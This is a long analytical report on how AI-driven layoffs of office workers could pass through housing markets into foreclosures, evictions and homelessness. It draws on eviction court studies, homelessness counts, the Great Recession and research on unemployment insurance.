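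Job losses alone seem not to produce a wave of foreclosures. Besides losing jobs, Houston in the 1980s had too many homes and weak lenders, and the areas hit by imports had owners who had borrowed against inflated prices. The pattern of losses in 2008 fits this. They were worst in places such as Las Vegas and Phoenix, where speculation and careless lending had gone furthest, and middling in Washington, Boston, San Francisco and Seattle, which are among the metropolitan areas most exposed to AI. But this judgement rests on a handful of episodes, and no city in them permanently lost a large share of its office jobs.

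Anderson and Kogler modelled that case by applying the national rise in unemployment and fall in home prices from the 2008 crisis to the areas most exposed to AI. Their model covered $196 billion in mortgages that fall outside the standard federal rules, such as loans to self-employed people. The share of loans that default over their lifetime rose from 3.6 to 7.4 percent. It rose by more than 8 percentage points in the most exposed cities and by 2.6 points in Riverside, California. They acknowledge that this geographic pattern follows from their assumptions, and RiskSpan sells this kind of modelling. The loans are also less than 2 percent of the mortgage market. A more useful result is that lenders' losses quadrupled while defaults only doubled, because lower home prices make each default more expensive.

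Austin looks most like Houston in 1982, because its prices have fallen steeply and many owners owe more than their homes are worth. Sen (2026) points out in *What a Bad 2027 for Housing Would Look Like* that recent weakness has been concentrated in the South and parts of the West, where builders put up the most homes, and that job growth in cities like Austin has helped to fill them. Layoffs would remove that support, but Austin would not be adding homes as fast as it did a few years ago, because apartment construction is shrinking quickly.

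Sen doubts that a downturn would force many owners to sell, because tens of millions have a low mortgage rate or no mortgage. A low payment would help the example owner through a lasting pay cut, but not through a year without pay. Sen also notes that national home prices did not fall after the dot-com crash of the early 2000s. But a national average can hide a bad local market. Anderson and Kogler point to Detroit, where the housing market declined with the car industry for years while national prices rose.

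### New AI money in the same cities

The cities with the most exposed office workers are also where many people are getting rich from AI. The typical San Francisco home was worth $1.48 million in October 2026, up 17.2 percent in a year, and many buyers of expensive homes were paying cash (Carbonaro, 2026, *How AI bubble burst could hit millions of homeowners*). Across the wider metropolitan area, a different index rose only 3.7 percent in the year to September, so the boom appears to be concentrated in the city.

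A laid-off homeowner in San Francisco can sell easily and repay the mortgage, but a laid-off renter is worse off than in an ordinary local slump because rents are rising instead of falling. The typical asking rent in the city was $4,820, about 26 percent, or roughly $1,000 a month, more than a year before. As long as AI money kept arriving, an office clerk who lost a job there would not get the cushion of lower rent that Notowidigdo describes.

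That money depends heavily on share prices. Between October 6 and November 20, 2026, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 18 percent and shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell 47.5 percent, before a partial rebound. The two dangers for home prices, office job losses and a fall in AI shares, partly offset each other. If AI succeeds well enough to replace many office workers, the owners of AI companies will probably remain rich, and if it disappoints, companies will cut fewer office jobs. But AI shares could still crash after companies have made their cuts.

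Some owners would then be in the same position as the households that borrowed through the import shock. Someone in San Francisco who loses a salary in 2027 might reasonably borrow against the past year's gain in home value, about $217,000 on the typical home. A 15 percent fall in prices would erase that gain, but the owner would still owe the loan.

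## From missed rent to eviction

How soon a laid-off renter loses their home depends largely on how long the landlord will wait. *Nonpayment and Eviction in the Rental Housing Market* (Humphries, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) studies this using property management firms' monthly records of what each tenant owed and paid. The records cover almost 6,000 tenancies between 2015 and 2019 in low-income neighbourhoods, mainly in the Midwest and more than half in Chicago.

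Half of the tenants fell at least a month behind at some point. Landlords started an eviction case against 24 percent of all tenants, usually once they owed two or three months' rent. The table follows tenants from the month they first fell a given distance behind:

| Months behind | Tenants who got this far | Later repaid everything (%) | Average further months in the home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,902 | 39 | 9.1 |
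| 2 | 1,680 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 1,082 | 3 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 680 | 1 | 3.3 |

Waiting makes sense for the landlord at first, because suing is expensive. Humphries and colleagues estimate that a case costs the equivalent of two to three months' rent in fees, legal bills and trouble, and the home then stands empty for about two months. But tenants who are two months behind rarely catch up. About 1,680 tenants ever fell that far behind, and landlords started about 1,390 cases, so two missed months usually led to court.

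By the same estimates, 85 percent of the tenants landlords sued would have missed at least three of the next twelve payments if they had stayed. Using a model of the rental market, Abramson (2024) also finds that the risk behind unpaid rent tends to persist. A laid-off analyst with years of on-time payments is a different case, and landlords did give longer-standing tenants more time. But the landlord, and often the analyst, can't know whether the old salary will come back.

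### Notice, court and removal

Once a landlord stops waiting for missed rent, the law determines how quickly an eviction can proceed. Gromis, Fellows and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating eviction prevalence across the United States*, found that some states require a few days' notice before a landlord can sue over unpaid rent, some require as many as 14 days, and some require none. Washington, D.C., required 30 days until January 2026, when a new law cut the period to 10 days, according to UPO (2026), an anti-poverty organisation in the city.

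The landlord then files the case and pays a court fee. In Cook County, which includes Chicago, the fee was at least $287 in 2019. The hearing often lasts only a few minutes. In several cities most tenants don't attend, so they lose by default. The judgment sets a date for the tenant to leave. If the tenant stays, the landlord can ask a sheriff or marshal to remove them and change the locks.

Eviction often takes a month from first notice to removal, but longer in some cities, according to Desmond and Gershenson's *Housing and Employment Insecurity among the Working Poor*. Good figures for the slower places are scarce. The Spokesman-Review reports that landlords in Washington State, where tenants gained a right to a lawyer, kept filing even though they knew a judgment would take longer.

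The example renter misses the first payment within a month of the last pay cheque. If the landlord acts after the third missed payment and the legal process takes a month, the renter is evicted about four months after the layoff, two months before the short shock ends. Where the process takes three months longer, the renter is still at home when the new job starts, but owes six months' rent, about $7,200. The new pay doesn't quite cover essentials, so the extra time probably only delays the eviction.

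Most cases end before an officer arrives. Collinson, Humphries and colleagues (2022), in *Eviction and Poverty in American Cities*, worked out what happens to cases in two large court systems. For every 100 cases that landlords file:

| | Cook County | New York City (unpaid rent only) |
|---|---|---|
| End in an eviction judgment | 65 | 35 |
| End with an officer removing the tenant | 17 | 11 |

Nationally, about half of all eviction cases end in a judgment. Many tenants who get notice are never sued. One landlord in the Midwestern ledgers gave notice to twice as many tenants as it sued. At that rate, 100 notices in Chicago would lead to 50 cases, 33 judgments and 8 removals.

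The removal figure undercounts lost homes because many tenants leave after the judgment and before the officer comes. The judgment figure may also be too low if the tenants have lost their salaries for good. In New York, 64 percent of the unpaid-rent cases that ended without a judgment ended in a settlement, almost always a payment plan. Someone with no income can't keep to a payment plan, and a landlord can go back to court when a tenant breaks one.

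### What a count of filings misses

Filings are the easiest step to count because courts record them. Gromis and colleagues estimate that landlords filed about 3.6 million cases a year against 2.7 million households between 2000 and 2018, so roughly a quarter were serial filings, meaning repeat cases against someone the landlord had already sued that year. In Maryland, where suing cost $15 to $25 and required no notice, serial filings made up 57 percent of cases, and in 2018 landlords filed 70 cases for every 100 renting households. Most of those families were not about to lose their homes, because their landlords were using the court to collect rent. Leung, Hepburn and Desmond, whose study The Journalist's Resource summarises, examined 8.1 million court records from 28 states to see how landlords use filings to extract extra money from tenants.

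Even a short notice period seems to reduce eviction filings a great deal. In metropolitan areas that straddle a state line, a rule requiring one to three days' notice was associated with a filing rate 44 percent lower than having no notice rule. In 2018 Camden, New Jersey, which had no such rule for unpaid rent, had 16.1 filings per 100 renting households, while Philadelphia, across the river, had 7.7. Differences in filing rates between cities can therefore reflect their laws more than their tenants' finances.

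Filing counts also miss tenants whose landlords tell them to leave, or pay them to, without suing, which happens often. Desmond and Gershenson cite an estimate of two such informal evictions in Milwaukee for every formal one. But in their own survey of the city's renters, formal evictions made up 42 percent of forced moves and informal ones 28 percent, so the ratio is very uncertain.

In Washington, D.C., eviction filings fell while completed evictions rose. According to New America's *DC Eviction Filings* (2025), landlords filed an average of 30,455 cases a year from 2016 to 2019 and were on course to file 12,565 in 2025. By then the city had banned suits over debts of less than $600 and introduced the 30-day notice. Completed evictions were on course to reach 2,031, up from 1,493 in fiscal year 2019. That is about one removal for every 20 filings before the pandemic and one for every 6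 in 2025. The new rules seem to have screened out small debts. The median tenant owed $4,502 at filing, three times as much as in 2018.

### Tenants' pay before and after court

Collinson and colleagues linked the court cases to payroll records. In the year before the landlord sued, earnings fell by an average of $340 a quarter, about a tenth of their pay, for tenants who later had a judgment entered against them, and by $157 a quarter for those who avoided one. Both groups' credit scores fell and their unpaid bills rose. Their hospital visits also increased in New York, where health records were available.

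For tenants who received a judgment, the fall in pay was only about a third as large as the one that came before mortgage defaults in the Chase bank records, probably because they had so little to spare. The average also hides a wide range, from people who lost everything to people whose pay never changed. The share of evicted tenants with any earnings in a quarter fell by only 1.3 percentage points, so a complete loss of work seems not to be the usual trigger. (A worker who lost a job and found another within the same quarter still counts as employed, so the records miss some layoffs.)

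Ordinary eviction cases are a weak guide to the effects of a mass layoff because they mostly involve people who were already poor and then had a bad year. In an AI shock, people who had been keeping up with their bills would lose a whole salary.

Losing a home can also cost someone their job. Desmond and Gershenson surveyed Milwaukee renters between 2009 and 2011 and compared workers who had been through a forced move with similar workers who hadn't. A forced move raised the chance of being laid off or fired within a year by 11 to 22 percentage points. They suggest reasons such as missed shifts for court dates and flat-hunting, longer commutes and stress. They also ran a similar analysis in reverse and found that the effect of job loss on forced moves was only a tenth as large.

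Matching similar people can't rule out that a hidden problem caused someone to lose both home and job. Collinson and colleagues had a better test, because courts in Cook County and New York assign cases to judges or courtrooms at random, and some judges are stricter than others. A tenant assigned a strict judge is more likely to get an eviction judgment for reasons unrelated to their own circumstances. Measured this way, a judgment cut earnings by 8 percent in the first year and 14 percent in the second, and made a shelter stay more likely. The effect on employment was under 2 percentage points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

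The 8 and 14 percent figures are safer to use. For a laid-off clerk, they would come on top of the loss from the layoff. An eviction case might also prolong that loss, because cases are usually public and both employers and landlords look them up.

### Did filings follow unemployment?

There seems to be no study of whether eviction filings rise after a plant closes. The best evidence from the Great Recession is national, and it shows a weak link between unemployment and eviction filings. Gromis and colleagues found that filings per renting household rose gradually from 2000, peaked around the recession and then declined. In 2011 landlords filed against 2.9 million households, about 7 percent more than the average for 2000 to 2018, although unemployment had roughly doubled during the recession. Part of that increase came from growth in the number of renters. In Milwaukee, formal evictions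 fell slightly after 2006.

Eviction bans make it hard to tell from the pandemic how job losses affect evictions. Filings fell to 8.6 percent of their normal level in April 2020, according to the Eviction Lab (2023), a research group at Princeton University. The Cleveland Fed's *Measuring Evictions during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2020) found that in places where the bans had lapsed, filings were back to normal by early July but not above it. Unemployment was very high, but laid-off workers were still receiving extra federal benefits.

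Washington, D.C., is the closest recent parallel to a wave of white-collar layoffs. The metropolitan area lost 103,900 jobs in the year to January 2026, overwhelmingly because of cuts to the federal workforce, according to UrbanTurf's *DOGE's Toll*. WIND's *Trump's workforce purge batters DC's job market* puts the city's unemployment rate at 5.3 percent in January 2025 and 6 percent that August. Eviction filings rose late and only modestly. New America's *DC Eviction Filings* (2026) counted 9,701 between June 2025 and February 2026. The highest monthly total was 1,231 in February, 16 percent above the average of the previous eight months, but the shorter notice period had just taken effect and alone would have brought some cases forward. Severance pay and savings may have delayed missed payments. It is too early to tell whether the layoffs are leading to evictions.

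In Minnesota, eviction filings rose much sooner after a sudden loss of wages. Thousands of federal immigration agents arrived in December 2025, and many immigrants stopped going to work. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Eviction filings shoot up in Minnesota amid ICE surge* reports that filings started climbing the same month and reached their highest level of the decade. Many of these families probably had small savings and couldn't claim unemployment benefits, which would make them a fair example of renters with no protection against lost income. But the raids can't explain all of these filings, because filings in the state were already high. 2025 as a whole was a record year, according to the Miami Herald (2026).

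When many people in a city are out of work, landlords might evict fewer of the tenants who fall behind, because an empty flat is harder to let and a tenant who pays something may be better than none. But in 2025 landlords in Travis County, which includes Austin, filed 30 percent more eviction cases than usual, even though Austin's apartment vacancy rate has risen by 5 percentage points since 2021. The unemployment rate is therefore a very weak basis for forecasting evictions, and the number of renters who will miss two or three payments is a better one.

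### Rent burden and filings now

In *Preliminary Analysis*, Hartley (2026) counted 1.23 million eviction filings in 2025 in the 38 city areas and 10 states that the Eviction Lab tracks, which are home to about a third of US renter households. That is one filing for every 13 renter households, and 3.2 percent below the average for 2023 and 2024. Landlords in Atlanta filed one case for every four renter households, compared with one for every 20 in New York City. The Eviction Lab (2025) found that filings in 2024 were about 4 percent below a typical pre-pandemic year, but more than 6 percent above it when New York is excluded.

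Rent burdens are at a record high, with 49 percent of renter households burdened. Since 2019 the increase has been largest among middle-income renters. The Harvard Joint Center for Housing Studies found that 49 percent of renters earning $45,000 to $75,000 were burdened in 2024, up by more than 9 percentage points. Among those earning $30,000 to $45,000, as many clerical workers do, the share was 72 percent. A heavy rent burden leaves a household less able to absorb a pay cut, but it poorly predicts where landlords file for eviction. In Gromis and colleagues' data, counties with higher burdens had only slightly higher filing rates, and the highest rates were in the relatively cheap Southeast.

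Surveys give conflicting evidence on whether more renters are falling behind. The Federal Reserve found that the share of renters who had been behind on rent at some point in the past year rose by 2 percentage points between 2024 and 2025. In the Philadelphia Fed survey, the share who had missed, underpaid or been late with rent in the past three months fell from about a quarter in early 2025 to a fifth in January 2026. Both could be right, since they cover different periods. About 12 percent of renters in the Philadelphia survey had missed payments because they lacked money and expected it to happen again, a share that has barely moved since mid-2024. These are the tenants landlords are most likely to sue, even without AI layoffs.

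### Who would lose a rented home

Professionals would probably be a small minority of the people evicted in an AI shock. In the Federal Reserve survey, 12 percent of adults with family incomes of $100,000 or more rent, compared with 44 percent of those with incomes of $25,000 to $50,000. If employers cut 500 professional jobs and 500 clerical ones, the lost spending might eliminate another 500 service jobs, as in the spillover case. Assuming the professionals come from the higher income band and the other workers from the lower one, 60 of the professionals would be renters, along with 220 clerks and 220 service workers.

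The 60 would also be less likely to fall behind on rent. In an ordinary year, renters in the higher band fall behind about a sixth as often as those in the lower one. Job loss would raise both rates a lot and probably narrow the gap, but the professionals would still start with more savings.

Younger professionals are more exposed. Since 44 percent of adults under 30 rent, 220 of the 500 would be renters instead of 60. Many of them can move back in with their parents, though. Nine percent of American adults neither own nor rent, and about two thirds of that group live with their parents. A 24-year-old who gives up a flat after two missed payments loses a home but doesn't appear in eviction statistics unless the landlord sues anyway. The Miami Herald describes a Minnesota family whose landlord took them to eviction court after they had already moved out. Some well-paid tenants do end up in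 court. New America found that luxury apartment buildings were among those with the most eviction filings in Washington. Even so, Ward 8 has 16 percent of the city's renters and accounted for 30 percent of filings.

Clerical workers are most at risk from the layoffs themselves. Many are older than the typical young professional and less likely to have parents who can take them in. A clerk who is the household's only earner would be in much the same position as the example renter.

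Service workers have the smallest financial cushion, so for a shock of a given size, landlords would probably sue them sooner. A waiter can fall behind on rent without losing the job. Evicted tenants in Chicago and New York had lost about a tenth of their pay on average in the year before the eviction case, and a restaurant near half-empty offices could easily cut its staff's hours by that much.

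## From lost housing to homelessness

Most tenants who lose their home in court never enter a homeless shelter. In the Chicago and New York court records, Collinson and colleagues found that 6 percent of tenants with an eviction judgment stayed in an emergency shelter in the following year, up from 1 percent in the year of the case. Most of the others found cheaper housing or moved in with relatives or friends, which American researchers call doubling up. Some slept in cars or outside and do not appear in shelter records.

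Whether a family sleeping on a friend's sofa counts as homeless depends on the country. The American definition covers people sleeping outside or in places not meant for living, in emergency shelters, and in temporary housing for homeless people. Most other developed countries also include people in insecure accommodation (O'Flaherty 2018, *Homelessness Research*). If an AI shock sent 100,000 laid-off workers to friends' sofas, the official count might barely change in the United States but would rise in Australia.

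### How the count works

On one night in late January, about 400 local planning bodies count homeless people for the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). They also report who used shelters during the year and how many beds they have. People in shelters are fairly easy to count, but to count people outside, most places rely on volunteers who walk or drive around at night. HUD requires the outdoor count only in odd years, though many places do it every year. Volunteers have no right to enter private property, so most counts leave out people in stairwells, parking garages and restaurants.

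A one-night count also depends on how long people stay homeless. In a steady state, O'Flaherty writes, the number homeless is the entry rate divided by the exit rate. This equals the number of people who become homeless each month multiplied by the average stay in months. A town where 100 people a month become homeless for three months each has 300 homeless people on a typical night. If higher rents lengthen the average stay to six months, it has 600, even though the same number of people become homeless each month.

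The national count has fallen for two years from a record high:

| January | People counted | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | more than 770,000 | +18% |
| 2025 | 745,652 | −3.4% |
| 2026 | nearly 700,000 | −6.3% |

The 2024 figures come from HUD (2024) and the 2026 figures from Focal News' *Federal Homelessness Count Falls 6.3% Nationwide, but Southern Nevada Sees 12% Rise* (2026). The 2025 fall was the first since 2016, according to Gonzalez Rice and Calabro (2026) of the National Low Income Housing Coalition. KFF's *Five Key Facts About People Experiencing Homelessness* (2026) reports that the 2025 total was still more than 30 percent above the pre-pandemic level of 2019, which would leave the 2026 total more than a fifth above that level.

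Job loss explains very little of these swings. The 18 percent jump came while national unemployment was below 4 percent. Immigration was part of the reason. The National Alliance to End Homelessness, an advocacy group, says that policies kept asylum seekers from working for nearly a year, which led many to turn to homeless services. The 2025 fall was largely a reversal of that rise. Homelessness fell by 12,500 people in New York State and 11,300 in Illinois, according to WRE News' *HUD* (2026), and those two states had seen the largest increases the year before. Together they account for about nine tenths of the net national fall of roughly 26,000. News From The States' *Year-over-year homelessness declines* (2026) reports that homelessness rose in 28 other states.

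The causes of the 2026 fall in homelessness are disputed. The Trump administration credits border security and public safety measures. The Alliance, which puts the fall at 6.7 percent, or 49,000 people, credits homeless services and calming rental markets (Schwartz 2026, *Nationwide Homeless Population Dropped 6.7%*). It also found no change in chronic homelessness, so the fall seems to have come from people with shorter spells. An income shock would add to this group, but its size can evidently change by tens of thousands in a year for unrelated reasons, so a modest rise caused by layoffs would be very hard to detect in the national total.

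### Personal misfortune and expensive housing

Researchers disagree about how much homelessness results from personal misfortunes, such as losing a job, falling ill or leaving a partner, and how much results from high rents and a shortage of vacant homes.

The effect of misfortune on homelessness is hard to measure because people who suffer misfortune often differ from others to begin with. To get around this, Curtis and colleagues (2013), whose study O'Flaherty describes, used a survey that followed families from births in 20 American cities between 1998 and 2000. They identified babies with severe health conditions that doctors believe are unrelated to the mother's behaviour, so which families were affected was close to random. Three years later, these families were considerably more likely to have been homeless than similar families whose babies did not have such conditions.

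Like a layoff, a child's illness cuts the hours parents can work, and it also adds to their bills. The survey counted even a single day of homelessness in the past year, so many of these spells were probably short.

Most people in deep poverty never become homeless, even in expensive cities, and analysts find it very difficult to predict who will, according to Local Housing Solutions, a housing policy website. In some cities the best single predictor is an earlier shelter stay. People usually seem to become homeless when they have almost no income and then face a crisis, such as an eviction or a family conflict.

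Supporters of the housing explanation start by comparing places. In their book *Homelessness Is a Housing Problem* (2022), Colburn and Aldern argue that rents and vacancy rates, not differences in poverty, drug use or mental illness, explain why some American cities have much more homelessness than others. Glynn, Byrne and Culhane found that a community's expected rate of homelessness begins to climb quickly once median rent exceeds about 30 percent of median income. O'Flaherty cites a study by Raphael (2010) in which metropolitan areas with tighter zoning rules had more homelessness, apparently because housing there cost more.

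Much of the disagreement arises because studies of individuals examine which people in a city become homeless, while studies of cities examine how many do. O'Flaherty connects the two by arguing that people become homeless when they are the "wrong person" in the "wrong place". An income that keeps someone housed in Detroit, where rents are low and winters cold, may not be enough in San Diego. In the study of newborns, a child's illness increased homelessness much more in cities with tight housing markets, as this theory predicts.

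An invented example shows how the two causes multiply. Suppose layoffs leave 1,000 renters in each of two cities with monthly incomes spread evenly between zero and $2,000, and nobody can spend more than half their income on a room. If the cheapest room costs $300, anyone with less than $600 a month is priced out, which is 300 people. If it costs $700, the cut-off is $1,400 and 700 people are priced out. Before the layoffs, when all of them earned more than $2,000, every one of them could pay in either city. (Far fewer than 300 or 700 would become homeless, because many have relatives or friends to take them in.)

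This also means that a national average, such as the number of additional homeless people for each extra point of unemployment, would be wrong almost everywhere, too high for cheap cities and too low for expensive ones. For this reason, O'Flaherty criticises studies that treat poverty and rent as separate causes, and recommends letting the effect of one depend on the other.

### Why homelessness did not double in the Great Recession

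Between 2007 and 2010 unemployment roughly doubled, to nearly 10 percent, but the one-night count of homeless people showed no trend. The early figures are poor, and O'Flaherty thinks they would not support strong conclusions, so a rise of several percent could have gone unnoticed, though not a doubling.

HUD's annual reports to Congress show that the number of people in families who used a shelter at some point in the year rose by about a fifth between 2007 and 2010. The number of single adults using shelters fell by a similar amount, so the total hardly changed.

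Doubling up probably absorbed much of the shock. Census Bureau researchers found that the number of households with an extra adult rose by about 11 percent between 2007 and 2010, while the number of all households grew by about 1 percent. That is more than 2 million additional shared households, several times the number of people who were homeless on any one night. Many of the extra adults were grown children who would never have gone to a shelter, so the increase doesn't measure how much homelessness was avoided, but it does suggest how much room relatives could offer. A couple with two children is harder to put up for long than a single adult, which may be one reason family shelter use rose.

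The housing market also helped limit homelessness. Builders had put up too many homes during the boom, and more than one in ten rental homes stood empty in 2009. A household that lost its home could usually find another to rent if it had some income. By O'Flaherty's reasoning, the recession put many more people in trouble but left fewer places where that trouble led to homelessness.

Federal prevention money came too late to explain most of this. Congress provided $1.5 billion for short-term help with rent and rehousing, and the programme ran from October 2009 to September 2012. Only the January 2010 count could reflect it, after less than four months of spending. The programme may have contributed to the later fall in homelessness, from about 637,000 people in 2010 to about 553,000 in 2017, but the evidence is weak. Popov estimated the effect of federal homelessness grants, including this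 money, by using the fact that the grant formula gives more to places with older housing. The estimate is hard to believe because, by O'Flaherty's calculation, it implies that each additional $100,000 created beds that would cost about $2.5 million a year.

In Popov's results, extra money reduced the number of people on the streets but raised the number in shelters. This illustrates another problem with shelter figures, which rise when there are more or better beds and fall when a city cuts its budget. The flat total in the recession could therefore partly reflect a shortage of beds, though people whom shelters turned away should in principle have appeared in the street count.

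The recovery was uneven, as the housing explanation predicts. From 2010 to 2017 homelessness fell about 23 percent in the rest of the country but rose sharply in New York City and Los Angeles, where rents are high, even though unemployment was falling there too. By 2017 the two cities had 23 percent of the country's homeless people and 5.4 percent of its population.

### How much an eviction adds

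Some of the 6 percent of evicted tenants who went to a shelter would have lost their housing even if they had won in court, because tenants who lose their cases are usually in worse trouble already. Collinson and colleagues accounted for this by comparing strict and lenient judges. They found that an eviction judgment raised the chance of a stay in an emergency shelter in the year after filing by 3.4 percentage points. Among tenants who avoided a judgment, the chance was 0.9 percent.

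Every 100 eviction judgments lead to three or four more adults in shelters. Since about 65 of every 100 cases in Cook County end in a judgment, 100 filings there lead to roughly two more. The effect was somewhat larger in New York, which has a tighter housing market but also a bigger shelter system and a legal right to shelter, so the difference is only weak evidence that tighter housing markets make the effect larger.

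The effect on shelter stays faded after the first year, but evicted tenants kept using other homelessness services. In the second year, an eviction judgment raised the chance of using any such service by 3.6 percentage points overall and by 6.8 points for women. The larger effect on women could matter if AI layoffs fall on clerical workers, most of whom are women.

By the study's estimate, court-ordered evictions in the two places put more than 3,600 adults a year into emergency shelters. If each stayed six months, about 1,800 would be there on a typical night. Even if all of them were in New York City, they would make up only about 3 percent of the close to 60,000 people sheltered there each night in 2018. The estimate leaves out children, other people not on the lease, and people who slept outside. Tripling it to allow for them would raise the share to about 9 percent. Most people in shelters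 seem to have got there some other way, such as leaving a relative's home.

### What an AI shock would add

Few of the office workers who lose jobs to AI would be at immediate risk of homelessness. The spillover case, with 1,000 office jobs and 500 service jobs cut, included about 500 renters. Even if landlords won a judgment against each of them, the Chicago and New York estimate implies only 17 more adults in emergency shelters within a year. Realistically, there would be far fewer judgments.

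That estimate is based on people far poorer than a typical laid-off clerk. In the two years before their eviction case, tenants in the study earned an average of about $1,300 a month in Cook County and $1,030 in New York, where the sample included only people who had received public benefits. The example renter earned $3,400 a month and would still make $2,380 after the long shock's 30 percent pay cut. The danger is greatest in the months without any pay, when the renter is poorer than almost all of those tenants. If relatives can offer a room for that long, the renter will probably not be counted as homeless.

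Some laid-off workers can't move in with relatives. People who moved to a technology hub for work may have no family nearby, as many newcomers to Houston found in the 1980s. Relatives who lose their jobs in the same wave of layoffs may need to rent out their spare room.

The larger risk is to low-paid renters in the same cities, whether they lose their jobs, lose hours or face higher rents. In San Francisco the typical asking rent was $4,820 in October 2026. The example renter would take home about $2,030 a month after the 30 percent cut, less than half of that rent. Split four ways, the rent would still be $1,205 each, or 59 percent of the renter's take-home pay. The same renter would have a much better chance of finding an affordable home in a city with falling rents and plenty of vacancies, such as Austin, so it would be a mistake to apply one national rate of homelessness per layoff to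 both cities.

San Francisco's homeless count fell by 4 percent between 2024 and 2026, according to the city's *2026 Point-in-Time Count*, but most of the recent jump in rents came after January 2026. If AI firms keep bringing in highly paid workers while other employers cut clerical staff, the city would have more people with reduced incomes and fewer rooms they can afford. These are O'Flaherty's two conditions, and the city had only the first in the Great Recession.

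Any increase in homelessness would take a long time to appear in the national figures. A renter laid off in April 2027 might lose an eviction case in August, stay with friends until spring 2028, and then enter a shelter. The first one-night count to include that person would be in January 2029. HUD published the 2025 count sixteen months after the night it was taken and the 2026 count about ten months after, so the 2029 figures might not be out until late 2029 or 2030. Local shelter intake records would show the change much sooner, particularly in New York City, which has to offer a place to any eligible family that asks.

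## What unemployment insurance prevented

A laid-off renter is in the most danger during the months without pay, and unemployment insurance is meant to cover part of those months. In a typical state, the weekly benefit is 1/26 of what the worker earned in their best recent 13-week quarter, or half their weekly pay, up to the state's cap. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2025) lists caps from $235 a week in Mississippi to over $1,000 in Massachusetts and Washington State.

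California's cap is still $450 (EDD, the state's benefits agency). Washington's rose to $1,208 for claims opened since July 2026 (Makings, 2026, *Average annual wage is up 4.9%, triggering increases to various state benefits*). These caps and Florida's $275 give the following replacement rates before tax. The first salary is the example renter's.

| Salary | Weekly pay | Florida (%) | California (%) | Washington State (%) |
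|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,800 | $785 | 35 | 50 | 50 |
| $60,000 | $1,154 | 24 | 39 | 50 |
| $100,000 | $1,923 | 14 | 23 | 50 |
| $150,000 | $2,885 | 10 | 16 | 42 |
| $200,000 | $3,846 | 7 | 12 | 31 |

Washington's cap on weekly benefits keeps up with pay because the law sets it at 63 percent of the state's average weekly wage, according to the Employment Security Department's *New average annual wage estimates adjust unemployment insurance and paid leave benefits* (2026). Florida's cap limits almost everyone. The average weekly benefit there, $265.92 according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Minimum Disaster Unemployment Assistance (DUA) Weekly Benefit Amount* (2026), is only $9 below the maximum. Florida also stops paying after 12 weeks when unemployment is low.

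### Who gets nothing

Claimants need recent earnings from a job they have lost, so a graduate who has never worked gets nothing. Washington requires 680 hours of work, about 17 weeks of full-time employment, which rules out most people who have had only a summer job. California requires as little as $1,300 in one quarter, but someone who earned $5,000 over a summer would get only $192 a week.

Independent contractors normally can't claim unemployment insurance either. A freelance translator whose clients switch to AI loses income but hasn't legally lost a job, and demand has so far fallen most clearly in online freelancing. *Unemployment Insurance as a Financial Stabilizer* (Flamang and Kancherla, 2022) cites research that put take-up at only 30 to 50 percent in normal times.

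### The estimate of 1.3 million foreclosures

The best-known evidence on benefits and housing is Hsu, Matsa and Melzer's *Unemployment Insurance as a Housing Market Stabilizer* (2018), which estimates that federal expansions of unemployment insurance prevented more than 1.3 million foreclosures in the Great Recession. An earlier version, *Positive Externalities of Social Insurance* (2014), sets out the calculation step by step and gives a figure of 1.4 million.

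In a Census Bureau survey of 64,922 households with mortgages, covering 1991 to 2010, about 5.4 percent had failed to make a full payment at some point in the previous year. In 14.7 percent of the households, someone had been out of work and looking for a job, and those households were 6.5 percentage points more likely to have missed a payment.

In 2011 a laid-off worker could collect at most about $6,000 in unemployment benefits in Mississippi and $28,000 in Massachusetts. States also differ in many other ways, so Hsu and colleagues looked at what happened when a state changed its own benefits. They then compared laid-off homeowners with homeowners in the same state and year who had kept their jobs.

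For every extra $1,000 in a state's maximum benefit, the share of laid-off owners who missed payments fell by about 0.25 percentage points. The benefit level made no difference to owners who kept their jobs, which is what we would expect if benefits caused the drop. An extra $3,600, a typical difference between states, removed about a seventh of the rise in missed payments that came with a layoff and about a quarter of the extra moves in the following year. The effect on moves was no smaller after three years, which suggests that benefits kept some people in their homes permanently, although the three-year comparison uses a much smaller sample.

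The effect varied a great deal between households. The table gives the fall in missed payments, in percentage points, for each extra $1,000 of maximum benefit:

| Laid-off owners | Regular benefits | Extended benefits, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| $500 or less in liquid savings | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| More than $500 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Home has equity | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Underwater | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Owes at least 120% of the home's value | 1.27 | 0.99 |

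The equity rows support Ganong and Noel's finding that even deeply underwater owners mostly default because they are short of cash. The savings rows are less encouraging for office workers, since benefits made almost no difference to owners with more than $500 in savings. Most of those owners probably found work before their money ran out. If a job search takes a year, many more households would run out of savings, so benefits should matter more to them than these figures suggest.

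Hsu and colleagues estimated how many foreclosures the federal government prevented by funding extra weeks of unemployment benefits from 2008. In May 2009, the extension ranged from 20 to 53 weeks, depending on the state. After allowing for each state's unemployment rate, they found that every $1,000 of extended benefits lowered the delinquency rate among laid-off homeowners by 0.31 percentage points. They multiplied this by the average extra benefit and by the share of households with a layoff, and estimated that the extension lowered the 2009 delinquency rate by 1.09 percentage points, or 14.2 percent. Applying that 14.2 percent reduction to the 2.32 million foreclosures that lenders started that year gives about 332,000 avoided. The total for July 2008 to December 2012 is 1.4 million.

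These are foreclosure starts, not completed foreclosures, so fewer homes were saved than the total suggests. The total assumes that each additional $1,000 does as much good as the last, although the average state was offering up to $17,700 extra in May 2009. It also assumes that the loans that benefits rescued would have entered foreclosure as often as other late loans. Hsu and colleagues tested this second assumption with loan records. They found that 38.9 percent of late loans entered foreclosure within two years, and that this rate barely varied with benefits.

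Their most doubtful assumption is that states with generous benefits weren't also better places to be unemployed. Kessler (2019), in *Does Unemployment Insurance Stabilize the Housing Market?*, reanalysed their data and found that these states were better places to be unemployed. Many states, like Washington, tie their maximum benefit to average wages, so benefits rise when the local economy does well. Laid-off homeowners miss fewer payments in a strong economy anyway. When Kessler allowed for this, the estimated effect fell by 64 percent for regular benefits and 42 percent for extended benefits, and neither remaining effect was statistically distinguishable from zero.

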